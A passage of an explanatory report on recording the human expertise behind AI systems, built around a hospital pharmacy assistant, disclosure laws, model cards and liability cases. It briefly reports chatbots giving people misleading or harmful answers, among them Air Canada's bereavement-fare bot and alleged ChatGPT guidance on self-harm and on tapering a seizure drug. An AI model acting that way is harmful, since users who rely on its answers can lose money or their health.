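Combining these measures in one index would be a mistake. Dividing points by hours, for example, makes the documents look about ten times as productive as the sample answers, but this compares only the average hour already spent on each. Another hour on documents might add very little if the collection already contains the important protocols, while an hour of writing answers about newborns might fill a gap.

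The hospital should report at least the amount of each input and its effect on the model's performance. The amount is easy to record and stays accurate when the hospital changes its model. The effect is more informative, but the hospital has to test it again after each change. NIST's July draft includes places to record a dataset's size and the share of it that is synthetic, but not hours of work or a particular dataset's effect on performance.

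### Whether people complete and use documentation

Most organisations don't prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it, according to the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed. The people who write it often gain little, because managers judge them on the products they build. They may leave questions blank or copy text from another system's documentation.

Fewer than 30% of public model cards contained any evaluation results, and many did not list limitations or uses to avoid. Some public documentation also gave the wrong licence. A wrong entry can be worse than a blank one, because readers have no reason to check further.

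Copying errors are easy to make even in careful work. In the July draft, NIST's default profile for models still describes the maintainer as the person responsible for "dataset maintenance", apparently because someone adapted the text from the profile for datasets. Reviewers can catch that error from the wording alone, but they would be much less likely to notice if the hospital copied last year's list of pharmacists into this year's record.

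Piorkowski and colleagues asked 35 people who build models to rate excerpts from six FactSheets on nine qualities, such as completeness, clarity and supporting evidence. Accuracy wasn't one of the nine, and a reader could hardly judge it without access to the model. The hospital therefore needs to check both clarity and accuracy. A nurse or pharmacist from outside the project can point out what is unclear, and someone with access to the files can compare a sample of entries with the originals. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend recording who reviewed the documentation and when.

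In another part of the IBM study, some participants had to consider what they knew about the model or its field that might not be obvious to others. This is also a good question for people filling in a record. A pharmacist, for instance, might mention that the sample answers assume adult patients, which they might otherwise consider too obvious to write down.

Even accurate documentation may have a limited effect. In one experiment that Winecoff and Bogen describe, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans. Overall, Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves the way organisations govern AI.

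Many practitioners skim a document and then arrange a meeting with the people who wrote it, which is a good reason to name an owner in every row. A short entry with a reachable owner may help more than ten pages without one. The hospital can't contact the annotators who worked on the developer's post-training because it doesn't know their names, so the developer's written documentation has to be more complete.

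These studies date from 2024 or earlier. Teams can now have a model draft much of their documentation, which should leave fewer blank fields. But a model can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, and it may make up a plausible one instead.

### Cost, confidentiality and staleness

A small pharmacy can't document everything, so it should begin with what it couldn't reconstruct later. A year on, it probably can't find out why three pharmacists disagreed about a missed tablet, or what someone told the annotators in a chat message, but it can repeat an ablation if it has kept the old files and can still run the same model. Winecoff and Bogen make a similar point about development processes, which nobody can reconstruct by examining the finished system.

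Recording these things at the time also takes less time overall. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that the people doing the work describe it as they go, with one staff member coordinating them. The pharmacist who writes a rule could record its source, reason and limits before the programmer puts it into use. That might take five minutes, while finding the same details later might take an afternoon of searching through old emails.

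Confidentiality is a reason to keep two versions of the record. The hospital's internal version should name each pharmacist so that colleagues can ask questions. The public version can give specialties and years of experience instead of names. Ferreira's example shows the same tension. Ferreira promises knowledge backed by a named expert, but the sample card identifies its expert only as an anonymous reliability engineer.

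The public version should leave out some technical details too. Someone who knows the exact threshold and examples behind the moderation filter may get around it more easily. Publishing the 200 test questions could let them enter a future model's training data. The hospital can still publish the filter's results and the topics of the questions.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. BSA (2025), a software industry trade group, asked NIST to protect sensitive proprietary information and adopt tiered documentation. Tiers make sense if a hospital that licenses a model can see more than the public, but they would be much less useful if only the developer could see the detailed tier. A developer could describe its annotators' qualifications and agreement rates without releasing any training examples, so trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold those facts.

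A longer record also goes out of date faster, as Amironesei and Dunietz warn. Software can help by filling in version numbers, counts and dates automatically, and practitioners often ask for this. But Winecoff and Bogen point out that the reasons behind decisions, which matter most when someone assesses a risk, are hard to record automatically. The most important entries are therefore also the most likely to become outdated.

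The pharmacy could give each handwritten entry a review date and have the software flag any entry whose date has passed. As soon as the model changes, the software should flag every measured contribution, whatever its review date.

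## What developers disclose and what the law requires

The hospital had to enter "Unknown" in its record for who contributed to the developer's post-training, what instructions they followed and how much they produced. Large developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, mainly to report tests of its abilities and risks. Since August 2025, the EU has also required a public summary of the training data. The hospital would find very few of the missing details in these documents.

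### Cards and summaries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a two-sentence section on crowd workers. The company finds them through data work platforms, and they choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The section doesn't give their number, qualifications or instructions. The next card, for the 5.2 models, probably adds little, since the commentator Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) found no meaningful differences between its summary of training and earlier ones.

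For the EU, Anthropic publishes a separate document for each model. The one for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), lists preference data used in reinforcement learning but doesn't say whose preferences they are. They could have come from crowd workers, specialists or users. They might not be human, since Anthropic also has its models rank answers using the company's constitution.

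OpenAI mentions no annotators or experts in the data and training section of its GPT-6 Astra card. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company and its vendors create data, and that "experienced professionals" helped produce examples of real-world knowledge work. OpenAI doesn't name their professions, so the hospital can't tell whether any were pharmacists.

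OpenAI also used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models that it doesn't name, including models from other companies. As with MedPsy, the people who trained those models may have influenced GPT-6 Astra indirectly.

OpenAI has been more open about health. A hospital would learn more about the company's medical experts from the announcement about its physician network than from the summary the law requires.

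Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven models based on it. It lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data for post-training. The wording is almost the same as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The summary also lists, under other sources, datasets that came "directly from its workforce". This phrase could refer to doctors writing answers or engineers rating them.

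Some cards also refer readers to an earlier card. The training data entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) begins by stating that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Readers may not learn from either card what people added between the two versions.

The table compares the sections on training in the Claude 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cards, and the three EU summaries:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
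|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributed | Crowd workers from data work platforms | Vendors and "experienced professionals" | Google's workforce, among other sources |
| What they did | Chose between answers, evaluated safety, tried to provoke bad behaviour | Created data, including examples of knowledge work | Not stated for the workforce |
| How many people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Qualifications | Not stated | "Experienced" | Not stated |
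| Instructions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share of the training data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effect on performance | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Because of these gaps, a reader can't check whether the companies used few experts or gave them poor instructions, but the gaps aren't evidence that they did. Marking the information as undisclosed would be more helpful than leaving it out, because the reader would then know there is something to ask about. For example, NVIDIA's own card for Google's Gemma 4 has a field for how the training data was labelled, and the entry is "Undisclosed".

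The reported size of the training data doesn't show how much experts contributed either. OpenAI and Anthropic both tick the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. If experts had written a million answers of 500 tokens each, their 500 million tokens would be less than 0.005% of the total. A developer could double the experts' work or end it without any visible change in the summary.

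### A fully open recipe

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes much more. It released the Tülu 3 models in November 2024 along with their post-training data, code and training settings. Lambert, the textbook author, was one of the project's leaders. A year later, Ai2 released Olmo 3 with the data for its base model as well.

Readers can therefore count the human input themselves. The fine-tuning set for Tülu 3 contains about 939,000 prompts, each with its source. About 9,500 of them, or roughly 1%, came from No Robots, a collection where people wrote both the questions and the answers. Other sources mix human and synthetic material, and readers can open them to see how much of each they contain. The Tülu 3 paper also reports how removing whole groups of data, such as the mathematics or safety examples, changed the scores. Ablations like this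 would let the hospital fill in its column for measured contribution.

Even so, the record has gaps where Ai2 built on work that others had not fully disclosed. Ai2 used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make the preference judgements, and can't describe the people who trained that model. It also relied on existing datasets, and could pass on only what their makers had recorded about who wrote them.

Ai2 doesn't depend on selling access to its models, so it has less to lose from publishing than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its example shows that a developer can keep and publish such a record, but not that a commercial developer could do so without hurting its business.

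### How outsiders grade the disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

Several indicators concern human input, including who created new data for the developer, what instructions they received and how the developer treated them. A general statement receives no credit. Asked how it acquires data, Google said in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that it used "most of these industry methods" and that its post-training data included vetted instruction data and human preferences. The researchers scored this answer 0 because a reader still couldn't tell which methods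 Google had used.

Under this strict standard, a company that discloses half of what an indicator covers may score the same as one that discloses nothing. The total also gives no extra weight to human input. Two companies with 40 points each could differ completely in what they disclose about their annotators, so the hospital should read the individual items.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the EU summaries separately for transparency and usefulness, using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). According to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab has found 80 summaries and graded 64. By its preliminary analysis, another 46 models need a summary but don't appear to have one.

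| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found only 39 summaries, so many have been published or found since. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the faults at that time. Many summaries were hard to find, and OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but did not say which version. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

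The lab is mainly interested in whether people can enforce their copyright and personal data rights, so its grades are a poor guide to how well developers document human domain knowledge. A developer could probably earn a good grade by listing every website it had crawled, even if it mentioned no experts.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

Developers leave out so much partly because the law lets them. Several laws require information about training data, but they were written for different readers:

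| Duty | Human input it reaches | Who sees the information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models (Annex XI) | Training methods and data, including annotation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU information for companies that build on a model (Annex XII) | The type, origin and curation of training data | Those companies | The same |
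| EU public summary | Data that people created, in general terms | Everyone | The same |
| EU documentation for high-risk systems (Annex IV) | Labelling, design choices and rules in the whole system | Authorities and assessment bodies | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's AB 2013 | Datasets for training, fine-tuning and testing | Everyone | None in the law itself |

### General-purpose models in the EU

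The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. These include the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rules apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's explanatory notice on the public summary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

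Article 53 and Annex XI require a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to describe how it trained the model, the main design choices and the reasons for them. The provider must also explain where the data came from, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how many data points there were. These requirements are broad enough to cover sample answers, comparisons and rubrics. The AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks, and must keep trade secrets confidential.

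Annex XII is for organisations that build the model into their own systems, as the hospital does. They are entitled to information about the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. The provider need not tell them the number of data points and may protect its trade secrets. A hospital in the EU could use this right to ask whether health professionals wrote any of the data, though it might get only a general answer.

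Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, which broadly means it is among the most capable. They still have to publish the summary.

The code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that experts drew up in 2025, includes a model documentation form. According to the European Commission, providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. In the part of the form meant for regulators, a provider describes the methods and resources it used to annotate data, and the models it used to generate synthetic data. This is the most direct request for information about human input in the EU's rules for these models. But a provider could answer by naming a labelling company and a software tool, because it isn't specifically asked for annotators' qualifications,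 instructions or agreement rates.

The public summary is much less detailed. Its template has questions about public datasets, licences, web crawlers, users' data and synthetic data, but none about annotators, so OpenAI's professionals and Google's workforce both appear under "Other sources of data". The Commission designed the template largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Developers deserve some criticism for vague answers, but even a careful developer could complete every field without explaining who provided the medical expertise used to train a model.

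An organisation that significantly modifies a model reports only the data it used for the modification, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. Providers that continue training a model after its release must update their summary of training data every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

The hospital's own fine-tuning is far too small to make it the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation generally becomes the provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. So nobody has to publish a summary of the pharmacists' sample answers, although they improved the assistant's score.

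### High-risk systems in the EU

The rules for high-risk systems cover more of the hospital's own work because they apply to the whole system, not just the model. An AI system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or if it is part of a product that an outside body must assess for safety. The pharmacy assistant could fall under the rules if the law treats it as a medical device that needs such an assessment. That would depend on how staff use it and on any exemption for devices that hospitals make for themselves.

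Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's general logic, its design choices, any ready-made models it builds on, and the training data, including how people labelled it. This documentation would include the children's dosing rule, as part of the system's logic, and a filter trained on pharmacists' labels. It is less clear whether the provider must document the retrieval collection, because the Act's data requirements mainly cover training, validation and testing data. But it would be hard to explain how the assistant works without describing the documents in that collection.

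Authorities can ask for the documentation, and an assessment body reads it where the law requires an outside assessment. People who use the system receive instructions that cover its accuracy and limits, but they would not normally see who wrote the labels.

Under the original Act, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A hospital should confirm the date for its kind of system before relying on the original timetable.

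### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have offered to the public in the state since 2022. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, how each dataset furthers the system's purpose, the number of data points (which may be given as a range), and whether the developer used synthetic data.

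The law goes further than the EU summary in one respect, because it requires developers to describe the types of labels in any labeled dataset. It also defines training to include fine-tuning, validation and testing. A developer that had doctors grade answers should therefore mention a dataset of medical grades, though it need not state who the doctors were or what they were told. The law does not cover system instructions, business rules, or documents that a system searches but is not trained on.

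The pharmacy assistant would probably be exempt, because AB 2013 applies to systems for members of the public and expressly excludes a hospital's medical staff from that group. The model's supplier would still have to comply if it also offered the model to the public.

The law specifies no penalty. Lawyers generally expect the state to enforce it through California's unfair competition law, under which a court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. For a large developer, that is a small sum unless a court counts every user as a separate violation.

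xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak and using terms too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That decision left the final outcome open, but it meant that developers couldn't put off publishing until the courts had decided.

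A company could comply with two newer state laws on the most advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027), without disclosing anything about its annotators. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A competitor that obtained a set of expert rubrics could train on them the same day, without paying the experts. Even a list of the experts' professions can reveal a developer's plans. If a developer suddenly hired 300 tax accountants, its competitors could guess what it would sell next.

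Another argument against disclosure is security. Detailed instructions can help people get around a filter, and someone who knew which small company supplied a model's medical answers might bribe its staff, or take a job there and insert errors.

The arguments for withholding information apply to some facts much more than to others. Open Future (2024), a European policy organisation, accepts that developers can't share all training data but argues that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket reason to withhold information about it. Basic facts about annotators, such as their number and qualifications, would reveal little about a company's plans if published after the model's release. OpenAI published such details for InstructGPT in 2022. It was under less commercial pressure then, but it still gives the number of physicians who contributed to HealthBench.

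A developer could disclose more sensitive facts to a regulator or an auditor. An auditor could read the files and confirm a statement such as "licensed pharmacists reviewed all the answers about doses" without publishing the answers. The EU already has part of this arrangement, because the AI Office can request technical documentation in confidence. But the hospital doesn't learn what the AI Office has read, and a regulator concerned mainly with copyright or catastrophic risks may never ask about pharmacists. The arrangement would help the hospital only if someone published a conclusion it could use.

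Reporting ranges instead of exact figures is another compromise, and both the EU and California allow it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* objects that the EU's ranges are too broad and leave considerable room for ambiguity. This is true for human input, because a range that starts at 10 trillion tokens doesn't show how much of it there is. Narrower ranges for expert-written answers alone, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000, would be informative and reveal little about the answers' content.

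Developers could also publish a summary of their instructions to annotators. It should cover decisions that affect many answers, such as whether annotators should prefer a cautious answer to a more complete one and whether they could look things up, but leave out examples that attackers might exploit. A company might publish an attractive summary while its annotators follow different guidance, which can happen when staff settle difficult cases in a chat room. An auditor could check for this by comparing the summary with the guidance annotators follow.

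The hospital doesn't have to wait for any of this to become law. Before it signs a contract, it can ask the supplier whether pharmacists contributed to post-training, which topics they covered, what they were told to do when sources disagreed, and how the supplier tested the result. It can offer to keep the answers confidential. If the supplier refuses, the hospital should leave "Unknown" in its record, add the date it asked, and test the model more thoroughly on the topics that matter most.

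## Responsibility for errors, performance claims and working conditions

If a wrong answer from the pharmacy assistant harms a patient, the developer may have to tell a court who contributed to its model, even if it refused to tell the hospital. Lawyers can demand documents that no company would publish. Several parties will have contributed to the answer: the developer trained the model, another company may have supplied training data, experts wrote or graded the material, a pharmacist owned the protocol, and the hospital assembled the system.

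### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid the full fare and applied within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

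*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is now a standard reference on liability for chatbots. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

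Rivers did not have to determine who had built the chatbot or written its answers. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a generative model, since the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada had to pay the customer because it had offered the answer. If a software supplier had caused the mistake, Air Canada would have had to recover the money from that supplier separately.

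The decision has limited weight elsewhere. It did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out, and Air Canada submitted very little evidence. The airline relied on terms in its tariff without supplying a copy. An airline with good records could have shown how it tested the chatbot and when somebody last compared its answers with the policy. But those records would have hurt the airline if they showed that staff had noticed the conflict and not corrected it.

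### Training guidelines as evidence

In the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, written guidance for a model became central evidence. Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their claim to argue that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm, as Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reported. The family's lawyers set out the changes in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*:

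| Date | Guidance on conversations about self-harm |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, and don't "change or quit the conversation", but don't encourage or enable self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content; "take extra care in risky situations" |

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Ostrovsky notes that the revised version still included an instruction for the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

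Based on these texts, the family's lawyers changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. They will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. OpenAI declined to discuss the details but said that it keeps refining its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In a November 2025 court filing, the company denied causing the death and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT.

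Dated guidelines are good evidence of what a company wanted its model to do, but weaker evidence of what the model learned. OpenAI launched GPT-4o five days after the May 2024 change, which left hardly any time for training. Either staff had already been working to the new instruction for some time, or the instruction did little to shape the model at launch. To find out, a court would need the instructions annotators followed, the dates of the training runs and test results from before and after the change. The complaint also points out that Raine used ChatGPT far more after February 2025, but the order of events doesn't prove that the new wording caused the increase.

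The family sued three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whose names the lawyers don't yet know. The lawyers hold the parent company responsible for publishing the Model Spec and Altman for directing safety policy. They targeted those they say made the decisions, and named none of the annotators or data suppliers who applied them.

It would be risky for a company to respond to this by writing less down, even though naming an owner for every rule, as the pharmacy's log does, also identifies potential defendants. In Moffatt's case, Rivers explained that when a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a good reason, an adjudicator may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. He applied this to the price of the fare, and the same reasoning could apply to a missing test report.

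No court has yet settled how far developers are liable for what their models tell people. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still pursuing their cases in San Francisco. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit close to the pharmacy's own work. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

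### One wrong dose and an outdated protocol

Suppose that on 18 November 2026 a doctor asks the pharmacy assistant for the treatment dose of enoxaparin for an 80 kg patient with severely reduced kidney function. The assistant recommends 80 mg twice a day, but the current protocol specifies once a day for such patients. The doctor prescribes double the correct daily amount, and the patient has a serious bleed.

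An investigator starts with the retrieval log. The model received a passage from version 2 of the protocol, which doesn't mention kidney function, and cited it. The collection's history shows that the pharmacist who selects the documents removed version 2 in March, when version 3 replaced it. A programmer brought it back on 2 November by restoring some files from a backup while preparing version 14 of the collection. The selection rule allows only current protocols, so version 2 should not have been there. The filter scored the answer 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6, and let it through.

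The investigator also wants to know whether the old protocol caused the mistake, since the assistant sometimes gets this question wrong anyway. The hospital has kept the model and the collection, so it can ask the same question 100 times. With the probabilities from the earlier retrieval example, the results would be:

| Protocol the model read | Times | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 70 | 7 |
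| Old | 30 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 34 |

Without the old protocol in the collection, the assistant would have read the current one all 100 times and given about 10 wrong answers, so the old protocol accounts for 24 of the 34 mistakes, or 71%. But according to the log, this mistake is one of the 27 that followed the old protocol. Only about 3 of those would have happened anyway, so the chance that the old protocol caused this one is 24 in 27, or 89%.

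In a civil case such as Moffatt's, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and both figures meet that standard. The log still makes the conclusion much harder to dispute. Without a log or a saved collection, the hospital might well have concluded that the model had hallucinated, and then changed supplier and left the old protocol in place.

The investigator can now name the people who supplied most of the inputs. That doesn't settle who was at fault:

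| Contributor | What the investigator knows | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model followed the passage it received | Whether it should have warned that the passage didn't cover kidney disease |
| Data supplier and its experts | Nothing; the hospital's entry is "Unknown" | Whether their material affected the answer at all |
| Author of version 2 | The protocol left out kidney function | Whether that was careless when it was written |
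| Programmer | Restored the backup | Whether anybody had said that the files needed checking |
| Pharmacist who selects documents | Approved version 14 | Whether the pharmacist had the time and software to compare it with version 13 |
| Doctor | Prescribed the dose | Whether a careful doctor would have opened the protocol |
| Hospital | Ran the assistant without a rule for this medicine | Whether its checks were reasonable for so dangerous a drug |

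Fault depends on what each person had a duty to do and could reasonably have done. A hospital's contract with a supplier may shift the cost from one to the other. The patient would probably claim against the hospital first, as Moffatt claimed against the airline.

A record can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong people. The software logs the programmer's name automatically, but a manager who cut the hours for checking documents would not appear in the log, even though that decision might matter more. The investigator should ask who set the working conditions as well as who did the work.

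### Presto's order takers

Some companies have attributed people's work to machines. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through restaurant orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, which Presto described as its own. Presto then introduced its own version, in which software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order. The system couldn't process any order without them. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto nevertheless claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. A more advanced version, which it began testing in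 June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto also reported that over 95% of orders went through without "intervention". The figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff and ignored the workers abroad. Presto could therefore advertise a rate above 95% for its own technology when no orders were completed without human help. Some executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that the company was advertising the accuracy without disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

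Presto agreed to an order to stop such violations, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2025) said it imposed no fine because the company had cooperated and taken steps to correct the problems. Presto had explained its use of human workers in detail in late 2023, but only after it learned of the investigation. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later announced a version that takes orders without off-site staff and calls on a restaurant worker only when it can't finish an order.

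### Nate's shopping app

The company Nate offered an app that it said could complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Saniger had told them that the app worked without human intervention except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the app's actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

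According to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate, the percentage of purchases the software completed, and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. This is a poor use of the trade secret argument, because competitors can learn almost nothing from the rate about how the software works, while investors can learn whether it works at all.

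The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022 on Nate's use of human labour (Fortune, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), so the prosecutors' account remains an allegation. The SEC has also brought a civil case.

### DoNotPay's untested lawyer

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained any lawyers to check their quality. The FTC also challenged a claim that the service could find breaches of the law on a small company's website using only an email address. It did not accuse DoNotPay of hiding workers.

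DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

The same standard would be sensible for the pharmacy. If the hospital wants to call its assistant "as good as a pharmacist", it needs pharmacists to answer the same 200 questions under similar conditions and someone independent to mark both sets of answers. The assistant's 74% score alone can't support this claim, because nobody knows how many a pharmacist would get right.

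### Human work in training and human work in use

A system that learned from experts isn't a fake. If everyone behind Presto's original product had gone home, its restaurants could not have taken any orders. The pharmacy assistant would still answer most questions as before without its pharmacists, because their knowledge is already in its parameters, documents and rules.

When people do the work behind a system, the cost rises with every customer, the service slows down when the workers are busy, and strangers may read what customers type. A buyer who believes that software is doing everything can't plan for these problems. When experts add their knowledge during training, the concern is instead that the system will do badly on topics they didn't cover.

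People may still answer questions openly. In November, the children's dosing rule sent 48 questions to the pharmacist on duty, and the assistant tells the nurse when a person is answering. Counting such answers as the machine's would be misleading. The filter withheld 780 of 4,100 answers that month. If pharmacists had written replacements under the assistant's name, the hospital could truthfully have reported that every nurse got an answer, even though the software had supplied at most 81% of the answers.

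The hospital should therefore report how many answers the system gave alone, how many a person checked first and how many a person wrote. NIST's action on human domain knowledge doesn't clearly require this, since a worker who enters a burger order adds little domain knowledge. NIST dropped the draft action on human labour that would have come closer to requiring it.

A company can also mislead people about how a model was trained. It might present a model's medical skill as developed without human help, when doctors wrote thousands of the answers used to train it. Such a claim is harder to disprove than Presto's because outsiders can't observe the doctors writing those answers.

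### The market for expert annotators

Those doctors may well have worked through one of several companies that recruit specialists for AI developers. One of these, Mercor, was founded by three 19-year-olds in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. It began supplying professionals to produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and described a network of more than five million experts.

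In July 2026 Mercor was paying more than $4 million a day to some 30,000 contractors, according to a New York Times article that appeared in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is less than 1% of Mercor's network, and it comes to about $133 a day each. Hourly pay varies widely. One advertisement for copywriters offered $45 and up, while the top of the range is $1,000, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

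The jobs can be very specific. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) mentions a physician who knows Rwanda's primary care system and a physicist who specialises in general relativity. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court. These are the companies' own descriptions of who is available. A hospital checking a supplier's expertise should ask who worked on the pharmacy questions, because the most qualified people in the supplier's network may never have seen those questions.

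### What the experts know about their work

The fullest account of the work comes from Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge. 科技迷M (2026) published it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Most of the workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

One of them, Katya, had lost marketing work to AI. Mercor had her join several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and rubrics. Nobody told her whose model it was or what it was for. Managers spoke only of "the client", and projects had code names. If workers found out the client's name, their contracts forbade them to tell anyone, even colleagues.

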